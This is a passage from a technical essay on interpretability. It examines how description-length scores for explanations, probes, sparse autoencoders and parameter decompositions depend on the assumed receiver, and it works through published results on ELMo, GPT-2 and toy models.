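Either measurement would describe the receiver that the researchers trained. The networks in the epiplexity experiments started with random weights and trained on up to billions of tokens, whereas a person reads one explanation after years of education. A low total for such a network would not show that the explanation suits a person.

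### Choosing a convenient receiver

If every score depends on a receiver, researchers can look for one that favours their own method. A researcher who prefers "copula verbs" to the list of words could report the result for linguists and leave out the one for laypeople.

The accuracy a receiver is assumed to start with can also make a result look more impressive. *TIP* recalculates the results of a study in which 47 students judged from symptoms whether patients had a disease. Students given a decision set, a collection of separate if-then rules, were right 97% of the time, and those given a decision list, whose rules must be read in order, were right 82% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues assume that guessing would have given 50%, so the error fell from 50% to 3% with the set (δ = 0.06) and to 18% with the list (δ = 0.36). If unaided students could already score 80%, the values would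 be 0.15 and 0.9, and the decision list would seem almost useless. The decision set is better in both calculations because the starting error is the same for both methods, but a different kind of receiver could reverse the order.

Defenders of these theories can answer that a measure with no named receiver still has one, and that hiding the choice makes it harder to criticise. Xu and colleagues call their explicit assumptions "a feature instead of a bug". But a researcher who names the receiver can still try ten and report only the best result. If each had an independent 5% chance of favouring a worthless method by luck, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the receiver before they see the results, as they would a code book.

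Researchers can also declare several receivers and report results for each. *Video-Index* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, takes a similar approach to test whether models can answer its questions through shortcuts. At the lowest level, a model sees only the answer choices, and at higher levels it receives more of the input. The benchmark gives a score for each level and identifies the first level at which the shortcuts come close to the reference score. Interpretability researchers could likewise test explanations on increasingly capable receivers and report where the ranking changes.

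V-entropy makes such a series easier to check. If one family of predictors contains another, the larger family's true V-entropy cannot be higher. A higher measured value would therefore suggest that the researchers had too little data or trained the larger receiver badly. Training a receiver badly can also make a rival's explanation look poor.

Testing several receivers multiplies the work, because each estimate of epiplexity requires training networks of several sizes, and each group of human readers would need its own study. The choice of receivers can also be criticized, since similar results from five transformers of different sizes might not be evidence about human readers. Finzi and colleagues used one type of architecture for most of their estimates, though they think this is unlikely to change how two datasets rank when the gap between their estimates is large.

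Measuring length for each declared receiver may not produce a single winner either. If one explanation is shorter for every declared receiver, the choice among those receivers does not matter. Otherwise, anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each receiver counts. In the copula example, both explanations average 308 bits if the linguist and the layperson count equally, so giving either reader slightly more weight decides the winner. A person comparing two finished explanations can leave such a tie unresolved, but someone must set the weights before an algorithm can search for explanations by minimising a single number.

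## Probing: does the best representation depend on the receiver?

Probing researchers have calculated description lengths for real networks and specified what the receiver knows, so the receiver's effect can be checked against measurements. They use probes to rank representations, which are the activations that different layers or networks produce for the same text. A representation ranks higher if it takes fewer bits to send a property of the text, such as each word's part of speech, to a receiver who already has the activations.

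Much of this work uses ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 represents each word in isolation, while layers 1 and 2 also reflect the rest of the sentence.

### Random labels as a control

A probe can score well because the activations represent parts of speech clearly, or because the probe has learned the task from its training examples. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*) gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

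| Probe on layer 1 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer memorises much better. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 makes it easier to recognise individual words, which would help a probe that memorises.

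### Sending the labels to Bob

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure bits instead of accuracy. Alice has the activations x and the labels y, while Bob has only the activations. If both of them had the same trained probe p, Alice could send the labels in this many bits:

L(labels given activations) = −Σ log2 p(y_i | x_i)

Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice must also convey what it has learned. Voita and Titov compare two ways of doing this.

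The variational code is a two-part code. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a type of network and on a prior, α, over its weights. Alice then trains a probe that has a range of plausible values for each weight, described by a distribution β. If θ stands for the weights, the total length is:

L_variational = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of β from α, is the number of bits needed to send the weights. A weight whose exact value hardly matters can keep a wide range, so it takes few bits to send. Hinton and van Camp introduced this scheme in 1993. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours small networks, so training also removes units the probe doesn't need.

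With the online code, Alice sends no weights at all. She and Bob agree on the type of network, its random seed and its learning algorithm, so they can train identical probes on the labels sent so far, as in Finzi and colleagues' first estimate of epiplexity. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels using a code that treats all tags as equally likely, then uses the latest probe to encode each later block. The blocks roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels. With K possible tags and blocks ending at t_1, t_2, ..., t_S, the length is:

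L_online = t_1 log2 K − Σ log2 p_θi(labels t_i + 1 to t_i+1 | their activations)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and θi stands for the weights after training on the first t_i labels. As in the epiplexity estimate, subtracting the length under the fully trained probe leaves the number of bits needed to teach the receiver the model.

### What the two codes measured

Voita and Titov sent 950,028 part-of-speech labels, each drawn from a set of 45 tags. Sending them without any learning would take more than 5,000 kilobits. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives each result for the real tags first, then for random tags like those of Hewitt and Liang.

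| ELMo layer | Accuracy (real / random) | Variational length in kilobits | Online length in kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags are less than 6 percentage points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, yet they take over 60% more bits. The probe also has to be larger to reach high accuracy on the random tags. At layer 1, training with the variational code left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

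For the real tags, layer 1 has the shortest description length under both codes, followed by layer 2 and then layer 0. Accuracy is less reliable here, since the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 reversed when Voita and Titov trained with a different random seed. The ranking by description length was the same for all five seeds they tried.

The codes do not always agree, though. Voita and Titov also tested seven language tasks, and on two of them the better of layers 1 and 2 depends on the code. These two tasks are recognising named entities, such as places, and classifying the relation between two words. The codes also disagree on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. They differ on whether layer 2 of the trained network is better than layer 2 of a network whose weights above layer 0 are random.

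| Task | Representations compared | Variational length in kilobits | Online length in kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Layer 1 / layer 2 | 27 / 30 | 27 / 26 |
| Relations | Layer 1 / layer 2 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 |
| Coreference | Trained / random | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

In these cases, the ranking reverses when the receiver changes from a Bob who receives weights under an agreed prior to a Bob who learns from successive blocks of labels. The first two reversals involve differences of only a few percent in at least one column and could be noise. The third is more surprising, because the variational code ranks an untrained layer above a trained one. On the other five tasks, the codes agree about layers 1 and 2.

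### What Bob knows

Bob has the activations for every word, which don't count toward the message length, and he can train a neural network exactly as Alice does. But he knows no grammar. The tags are just numbers to him, and he has no reason to expect a noun after "the". He has to learn everything about parts of speech from the labels Alice sends.

By contrast, a human linguist who was given the sentence could tag most words without any help from Alice, but could not interpret a list of a thousand activations. The 96 kilobits therefore measure how readily a new neural network can learn the tags from layer 1, and would be a poor estimate of how much Alice must tell a linguist.

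Suppose Bob already had the table of random tags. In the control task, the word alone determines the tag, so if Bob could also see the text, Alice would not need to send any of the 515 kilobits. If he had only the activations, he might still need some bits to learn to recognise each word, since a word's activations at layer 1 change with the sentence. Voita and Titov did not test such a Bob, but his advantage follows from how the control task works. The table would not help him with the real tags, so the random tags could be the shorter message for him. That would reverse the order of the two tasks even though the activations are the same.

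Even without the table, a Bob who could see the text might do much better than the neural network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best method for the control task is simple lookup, which gives each word its tag from the training data and gives unfamiliar words the most common tag. A Bob who used lookup would need to receive each word's tag only once. If the text had, say, 40,000 distinct words, their tags would take at most 220 kilobits, since specifying one of 45 tags takes about 5.5 bits. Much of the 515 kilobits would then be due to the neural network's inefficiency at storing a table.

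Bob is supposed to be ignorant, because if he already knew the answers, we would learn nothing about ELMo from the length of the message. This is a good reason to use an ignorant Bob when comparing two layers on the same task. It is less convincing when comparing two tasks, because a neural network that starts with no knowledge of either may still learn one kind of pattern much more easily than another.

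### Ten similar receivers

Voita and Titov report that description length, unlike accuracy, gives stable results across ten probe settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of the settings, but the random tags took more bits to encode in all ten. For each task, the layers also ranked in the same order by description length in all ten settings.

The lengths themselves were stable only for the real tags. At layer 1, the online length was 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags and 477 to 790 kilobits for the random tags. The smallest probes needed the most bits for the random tags, presumably because they had the least capacity to memorise them.

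The ten settings are also very similar. Every probe was a nonlinear feed-forward network with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. All were trained with the same optimiser from random weights, so none had learned anything about language beforehand. The results show that probe size made no difference to the rankings within this family, but they don't show whether a different kind of receiver would produce the same rankings.

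*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a less similar receiver, prompting a pretrained language model for labels instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. A pretrained receiver makes it harder to separate the probe's knowledge from the representation's.

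### How many labels Bob will receive

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) repeated the part-of-speech test on ELMo using Voita and Titov's probe design, and found that the best layer changed with the amount of data. Lower scores in this table mean shorter messages.

| Labels sent | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
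| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 is best for a short message and worst for a long one. Bob needs more teaching before he can use layer 1 well, but each label then takes fewer bits. The copula example worked the same way, since using the technical term was shorter only after enough uses to make up for the length of its definition.

The same figures show that the better layer depends on how much training Bob has already had. Whitney and colleagues report that a probe trained on all 474,838 labels has an average loss of 0.17 per label on layer 0 and 0.08 on layer 1. For a Bob with this training, another 461 labels would therefore add about 78 to the total with layer 0 and 37 with layer 1. For an untrained Bob, the same number of labels adds 885 with layer 0 and 1,009 with layer 1. Layer 0 is better for a beginner and layer 1 for an experienced receiver.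 This is the clearest ranking reversal in the probing literature, and it comes only from the receiver's knowledge, since both receive the same number of labels.

Whitney and colleagues found a similar change when they compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 labels, the best representation came from a network trained on the digit images, which scored 94 against 123 for features from a network trained on photographs. With 31,936 labels, the photograph network's features were best, scoring 2,165 against 4,898.

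They also give an extreme case that can be worked out by logic, in which a label depends on whether certain digits in a binary string add up to an odd or even number. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the original string. The unreliable copy is better at first because Bob can use it immediately. Once he has seen enough examples to work out which digits matter, the original string lets him predict every label correctly.

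Their solution is to decide in advance how accurate the probe has to be. If ε is the acceptable loss per label, the surplus description length adds up only the loss above ε while Bob is learning:

surplus = Σ max(0, loss after i labels − ε)

With ε set to 0.1, layer 1 scores 2,765 and layer 2 scores 7,070. Layer 0 never reaches the target, so the method gives only a lower limit of about 40,900 for its score. With 461 labels, no layer reaches the target, so by this method there is too little data to decide.

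With enough data, the score depends on ε but not on the size of the dataset. Layers 0 and 1 both reach a loss of about 0.75 after 461 labels, but layer 0 accumulates less loss on the way. Someone who would accept a loss of 0.75 should therefore prefer layer 0. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures depend on the probe's design and learning algorithm, and suggest that future work could combine several algorithms.

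### Letting Bob adjust the representation

A small preliminary study found that some rankings of word vectors reversed when Bob could adjust the vectors while training his probe, instead of having to use them as they were. *EigenNoise* (Heidenreich and Williams, 2022) compared three sets of these vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. GloVe vectors come from training on a large collection of text, EigenNoise vectors come from a formula that uses only the relative frequencies of words, and the third set was random.

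The table gives online lengths for part-of-speech tags. Heidenreich and Williams give the unit as kilobits in one place and kilobytes in another, but this doesn't affect the order.

| Vectors compared | Words Bob sees on each side | Fixed vectors | Adjustable vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenNoise / random | 0 | 221.9 / 157.8 | 110.8 / 137.7 |
| EigenNoise / GloVe | 10 | 239.0 / 142.4 | 96.9 / 104.4 |

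EigenNoise loses both comparisons when the vectors are fixed and wins both when Bob can adjust them. The differences are large compared with the variation between the three random seeds. However, when Bob can adjust the vectors, he is no longer just reading a representation, so the last column mainly shows which vectors are a good starting point for further learning. GloVe also remained slightly more accurate than EigenNoise in the second comparison, at 90.5% against 89.6%.

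### The case for a stronger probe

Researchers often prefer simple probes because they have less capacity to learn the task by themselves. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe available. They see probing as a way to estimate Shannon's mutual information, which is how much an ideal receiver with unlimited computing power could learn about the property from the representation. A real probe can only underestimate this, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. On this view, there is no distinction between reading the tags and learning the task, as Hewitt and Liang had proposed. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language includes memorising its words.

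Their argument implies that BERT, a language model that represents words in context, contains exactly as much information about grammar as the original text, a consequence they describe as cynical. BERT almost certainly gives different activations for different sentences, so an ideal receiver could reconstruct the sentence from the activations. The same goes for any other representation from which the text can be recovered, so these representations cannot be ranked by assuming an ideal receiver. Similarly, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text to someone with unlimited computing power.

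Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector for each word. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, since an ideal receiver could identify the word from BERT's activations and look up its fastText vector. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For English parts of speech, BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty per word and fastText left 0.39. For Turkish, BERT left 0.36 and fastText only 0.23, although an ideal receiver would do at least as well with BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages.

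Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a receiver can extract the information. They leave the definition of ease to later work. Voita and Titov's codes provide one definition, because they measure the effort of learning as well as the final result. The argument for a stronger probe is sound if the aim is to measure total information, but it doesn't help researchers choose between layers, because asking which layer is best makes sense only for a limited receiver.

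### Writing down what the receiver believes

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the receiver's beliefs part of the definition. Their receiver is an agent with a set of possible models, a prior over them, and the N labelled examples d_N it has seen so far. The agent's Bayesian mutual information is the number of bits per label that it saves by looking at the representation:

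I(R → T | d_N) = H_agent(T | d_N) − H_agent(T | R, d_N)

Both terms use the agent's own predictions but average the resulting code lengths over what really happens. Unlike V-information, the result can be negative if the agent has misleading beliefs. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but an agent believes that the second coin will match the first with probability 2/3. Without seeing the first coin, the agent needs 1 bit for the second. After seeing it, the agent needs 0.58 bits when the coins match and 1.58 when they differ, or about 1.08 on average. Seeing the first coin therefore adds about 0.08 bits to this agent's average code length.

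Pimentel and Cotterell start with an agent that knows nothing about the task and plot how much it gains as it sees more examples. They tested this on labelling grammatical links between words in English. With very few examples, the agent did worse using activations from BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, than it would have by counting how often each label occurred, while fastText already helped. With all the data, ALBERT was best. They attribute the early losses to the agent's weak prior, which let it overfit to a few examples with very long lists of activations. If that is right, a receiver with a better prior might need fewer examples before BERT helped it more than fastText.

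They also criticise description length as a score because it keeps growing with the number of labels. Their own measure settles at the true amount of information if the agent's models can express the truth, but that is the same value that made the ideal receiver useless for ranking. The curve is therefore useful only while the agent is still learning, and its shape there depends on the prior.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, also take a Bayesian approach and find that fastText suits some tasks better than BERT. They use the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a type of probe gives to the labels before it has learned from them. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) summarises the method as taking, for each representation, the highest evidence that any probe in a chosen class achieves. A higher probability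 means a shorter code, so this measures each representation with the receiver that gives it the shortest code. The comparison is fair in that no representation is judged with an unsuitable probe. However, the winner may not be the best choice for a given receiver, because the code lengths compared may come from different receivers.

### Probes in 2026

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to the activations of models that write out their reasoning. Its probes predict which activations will work when researchers insert them into another run of the model. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.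 One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Researchers choose a control based on what they think the receiver might exploit, which was word identity for ELMo and is position here.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) use MDL probes to score explanations themselves. A highlight explanation gives every word in the input an importance score, to show users which words influenced the answer. The researchers gave language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one that placed the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara. They then tested whether the highlights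 revealed where a model's answer came from, the passage or its memory.

In this test, Alice's labels are "passage" and "memory". Bob is a small neural network whose input is the five highest importance scores from each explanation. The network trains on a tenth of the cases before the coding begins and updates after every ten cases. The fewer bits per case Bob needs, the better the explanation method.

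Sun and colleagues found similar trends with a second measure, the share of the uncertainty about the label that the scores remove. For contradictory passages, masking each word in turn and measuring the effect on the answer typically removed about 20%. Their own method, MechLight, which uses the attention of one selected component of the model, removed about 17%. Two widely used methods, based on gradients and on attention in the last layer, removed about 9%. MechLight did best when the passage was irrelevant to the question and when the model had to choose between two passages.

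The study uses five scores because people tend to focus on a few causes, and it repeats some tests with three and nine because human short-term memory is limited. But its Bob receives only the scores, not the words. If two explanations have identical scores but one highlights "Ankara" and the other highlights "The", Bob gets the same message from both, though only the first would help a person see where the answer came from. Sun and colleagues did find explanations that highlighted words such as "The", names near the answer, or parts of the question. They use a separate measure, the rank of the answer word, to detect such failures.

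Sun and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Sun (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether it seems understandable to users, and whether it helps them achieve their goals. The number of bits Bob needs is evidence that the importance scores carry information about the model's behaviour. A user who sees the highlighted words but not the exact scores receives a different message, whose length the study does not measure.

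## Circuits and learned features: does the shortest account depend on the receiver?

A probe tests for one property that researchers chose in advance, and Bob already has the activations. Researchers who study features and circuits want to explain the activations or the computation behind them, so their messages must contain more. These researchers also say less about the receiver. Three methods measure such explanations in bits, and what each formula leaves out is the best evidence of what the method assumes about the receiver.

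### Sending activations as a list of features

An SAE describes an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from its dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* treats this description as a message to a receiver who has to rebuild the activation. For each token (a word or part of a word), the sender lists the active features and their strengths. The receiver also needs the decoder, which turns the list back into an activation, but the sender transmits it only once.

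Let L0 be the number of active features, D the number of features in the dictionary, and B the number of bits for each strength. The list then takes at most about this many bits per token:

L0 × (B + log2 D)

The term log2 D is the number of bits needed to pick one feature out of D. Researchers usually train SAEs to keep L0 low because they assume fewer active features are easier to interpret. Under the formula, though, lowering L0 too far can make the description longer. An SAE with fewer active features usually needs a larger dictionary to stay equally accurate, and each feature in a larger dictionary takes more bits to identify.

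The paper's example is the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Each of its activations has 768 numbers. A public SAE for one of its layers has 25,000 features, with 65 active per token. Identifying each active feature takes 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, so the full list takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

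At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is active for each text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this dictionary has 50,257^128 entries and picking one takes 1,999 bits. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula adds the 7 bits for the strength, giving 2,006 bits.

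| Message | Published bits per token | Bits per token by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| One entry per text | 13,993 | 2,006 |
| Raw activation | 5,376 | 5,376 |

The SAE is still the shortest after the correction, but the other two change places.

### Who already has the dictionary?

These figures exclude the dictionary, which the paper leaves out because it is sent only once, as Hinton and Zemel did with the bits needed to describe the model. The SAE's dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, and sending them at 7 bits each takes about 134 million bits. The SAE then saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the raw activation, so it takes roughly 34,000 tokens to offset the bits spent on the dictionary.

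A computer can process that many tokens very quickly, but a person may want to understand only a single passage of 128 tokens. For that passage, the raw activations take about 688,000 bits, while the SAE's lists and dictionary together take nearly 135 million. The SAE description is therefore shorter only for a receiver who will see a lot of text or already has the dictionary.

The dictionary of texts would take more bits to store than it could ever save, because it has about 10^602 entries. The 2,006-bit figure applies only to a receiver that already holds the dictionary, and no such receiver could exist.

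A more realistic receiver has a copy of GPT-2. The sender could then transmit only the text, at 15.6 bits per token, and the receiver could run the model to get the exact activations. This message is about 90 times shorter than the SAE's. The SAE gives the shortest of these messages only for a receiver who has the dictionary but not the network. Researchers who study GPT-2 generally have both, and they use an SAE because the text alone doesn't help them understand the activations.

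The comparison with lossless messages is also slightly unfair, as the paper concedes, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations. As a rough calculation, if the missing 7% is spread evenly over the 768 numbers, correcting each one to the precision of the raw message takes about 5.1 bits instead of 7. The corrections then add about 3,900 bits, for a total of about 5,300, barely less than the 5,376 for the raw activation. A receiver who needs the activations at full precision would gain almost nothing from the SAE, even without counting the bits needed to send the dictionary.

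### Parameters, edges or program length

Researchers also disagree about what to count. One objection to SAEs is that they make the description of a network longer. The dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 has 19.2 million numbers, so dictionaries of this size for all 12 layers would have about 230 million, compared with about 124 million parameters in the network.

Defenders reply that they want to describe the network together with everything it does on a dataset, and this combination is far larger than the network alone. Only a few features are active on each text, and the same features reappear in other texts, so the description can be short even if the dictionary is long. If every text had its own feature, the description would be poor because its length would grow in proportion to the dataset.

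The reply leaves open what counts as a part of the network and when a part counts as active. One alternative is to write the network as a series of additions and multiplications and count the connections, or edges, between them. It is unclear whether SAEs would do better by this count than the original network. Another alternative is to measure the length of the shortest program that reproduces the network's behaviour on the dataset. By this measure, a program that stores the network and the texts, then runs the network on the texts, would probably do better than any SAE.

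Each count suits a different receiver. The number of parameters matters to someone who must receive every number, and the number of edges matters to someone who traces the calculation step by step. Program length is the relevant count when the receiver is a computer with plenty of time. Formal proofs are another candidate, and compact proofs have the advantage of a well-defined checker. The dispute is hard to settle in general because participants have not agreed on who should be able to use the description.

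### A rule added for human readers

The shortest code for a computer may be unreadable to a person, so *Interpretability as Compression* adds a condition called independent additivity. It requires the explanation of a set of features to be the sum of the explanations of each feature. For example, someone who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" can understand "big blue bouncy ball" without learning anything about the combination.

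The condition is needed because human working memory is limited. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains over 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. An ordinary SAE meets the condition because each active feature adds its own fixed list of numbers to the rebuilt activation, whatever else is active. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but one feature's effect could then depend on all the others.

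The method therefore has two receivers. A computer decodes the message and determines its length in bits, while a human reader's limits restrict which codes the sender may use. The method does not measure those limits in bits. If the computer were the only receiver, the restriction would be pointless, because ruling out codes can never make the shortest message shorter.

The researchers tested the approach on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes but the same reconstruction error, and calculated each SAE's description length from how often its features activated at each strength.

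| Type of SAE | What its features looked like | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary, many active features | Points and small fragments of digits | Long |
| Medium | Strokes that could belong to several digits | Shortest |
| Large dictionary, few active features | Nearly whole digits | Long |

The researchers considered the strokes a meaningful way to break up the digits and found the point-like features less interpretable. In this case, the computer's count and the human judgement agreed. The evidence is limited, because the researchers did the judging themselves and digits are much simpler than language. The count also leaves out the length of the dictionary's own description. Including it would favour smaller dictionaries, especially for a receiver who will see only a few images.

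### When to split a feature

Larger SAEs often split one feature into several narrower ones. Splitting can be useful if it reveals a new distinction, but one SAE learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Preferring few active features encourages such splitting, as a small example in the paper shows.

Suppose two properties, A and B, can occur separately or together. One SAE has a feature for each property and activates both features when A and B occur together. Another has three features, "only A", "only B" and "both", and never activates more than one. The second SAE has fewer active features on average, so a rule that rewards sparsity always selects it.

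Description length doesn't always choose it. Let H(p) be the average number of bits needed to send whether a feature with probability p is active. The two SAEs then take:

two features: H(P(A)) + H(P(B))

three features: H(P(only A)) + H(P(only B)) + H(P(both))

The table applies these formulas to invented probabilities in which A and B each occur in 10% of cases. The last column is for another receiver, who knows how often each combination occurs and uses a single code for the combinations.

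| How often both occur | Two features | Three features | Either SAE, with a code for combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as expected by chance | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits | 0.938 bits |
| 8% | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits | 0.680 bits |

The two-feature SAE is shorter if A and B occur together only by chance, and the three-feature SAE is shorter if they usually occur together. For the receiver in the last column, both SAEs take the same number of bits, because each only has to convey which of four combinations occurred. Description length then gives no reason to split the features or to keep them whole. The lengths differ in the middle columns because independent additivity makes the sender encode each feature separately, which suits a reader who understands features one at a time.

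A receiver's background knowledge can also shorten the message. All birds are animals, so a sender can first say whether a text mentions an animal and, only if it does, whether it mentions a bird. If 40% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, this takes 1.37 bits per text, compared with 1.44 bits for separate "bird" and "other animal" features. The saving requires a receiver who knows that "bird" belongs under "animal". This scheme also activates two features whenever there is a bird, so it would never be chosen on the basis of sparsity.

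Even with a fixed dictionary, two accounts of an activation can be equally sparse, so that which is shorter depends on the receiver's expectations. Suppose a third feature equals the second minus three times the first. An activation that is the sum of one unit each of the first and second features is also the sum of four units of the first and one of the third. Both accounts are exact and use two features, though their English labels might be very different. A receiver who expects strengths near 1 will find the first account shorter, but one who expects the first feature to be strong may not.

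### From activations to parameters

While SAEs describe the results of a network's computation, another group of methods describes the parameters that do the computing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's parameters into components. The researchers derived three requirements from the MDL rule: the components must add up to the original parameters, as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

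The paper contrasts this with a neuron-by-neuron account of a network, which would be perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. For example, the parameters that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. APD is meant to collect them into one component, which is necessary only for inputs that involve the fact.

APD measures simplicity by rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. Rank is closely related to description length. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but if its rank is one, a sender can specify it with one column and one row, or 1,536 numbers. This shortens the description for a receiver who can multiply a column by a row, but low rank does not indicate whether a person would recognise what the matrix does.

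Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over more than one layer. APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors in all three, but it required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a later version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to split a small but real language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD produces rank-one matrices called subcomponents and can group them into larger components afterwards. The researchers found most subcomponents interpretable by themselves. One responds to some copula verbs. The label "copula verbs" would be short for a linguist but would still need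 corrections for the copulas that the subcomponent ignores.

### Two receivers in one formula

The grouping step in VPD is unusual because Bushnaq and colleagues describe the receiver of the message. They imagine two kinds of receiver and add the message lengths for both.

One receiver gets explanations for a whole dataset. The sender first transmits all k components, then names the ones that matter for each input, using log2 k bits per name. Bushnaq and colleagues don't count the bits used to send the components in the first step. They want this receiver's message to be short because reusing the same components makes it easier to combine explanations of many inputs into one.

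The other receiver gets the explanation of a single input and has no stock of components. The sender must transmit the actual numbers in every component that matters, which takes space in proportion to the component's rank. Bushnaq and colleagues want this message to be short because they assume that longer ones are harder to understand. The total cost is:

Σ s_i × (log2 k + α × r_i)

Here s_i is the number of times component i matters, r_i is its rank, and α is the weight given to the receiver of a single input.

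Whether to merge two subcomponents depends on α. Suppose two subcomponents each matter for 100 inputs, 50 of them shared. With about 1,000 components, a name takes 10 bits. Keeping the subcomponents separate requires 200 names and 200 matrices. Once merged, they matter for 150 inputs, which requires only 150 names but 300 matrices, because the sender transmits both matrices for each input.

| Grouping | Names for the whole dataset | Matrices for single inputs | Total if α = 2 | Total if α = 8 |
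|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2,000 bits | 200 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Merged | 1,500 bits | 300 | 2,100 | 3,900 |

The receiver of the whole dataset gets a shorter message if the subcomponents are merged, and the receiver of single inputs gets a shorter one if they are separate. The two would disagree about any such pair that sometimes, but not always, occurs together. The weight α decides between them. If c is the probability that one subcomponent matters when the other does, Bushnaq and colleagues show that merging shortens the total when:

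α < c / (1 − c) × (log2 k) / 2

In the example, c is one half and the threshold is 5. Changing a single setting in a published method can therefore reverse the ranking. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they did not tune α carefully, partly because the subcomponents were already fairly interpretable without grouping.

Taking the second receiver literally would require a very large α. At 7 bits per number, the 1,536 numbers in a rank-one matrix of the size above take 10,752 bits. With α at that value, merging two subcomponents would shorten the description only if they occurred together more than 99.9% of the time. Using a smaller α means assuming that the receiver of a single input can already describe the matrices more briefly, as a person with good labels for them might.

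How precise the numbers must be also depends on the receiver. An error in a component does damage every time the component matters, so the sender must be more precise about components that matter often. Bushnaq and colleagues show that the bits needed per number grow with the logarithm of how often the component matters. If the damage rises with the square of the error, a component that matters four times as often needs one more bit per number. A receiver interested in only a few inputs could manage with less precise numbers.

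### Which description should be short?

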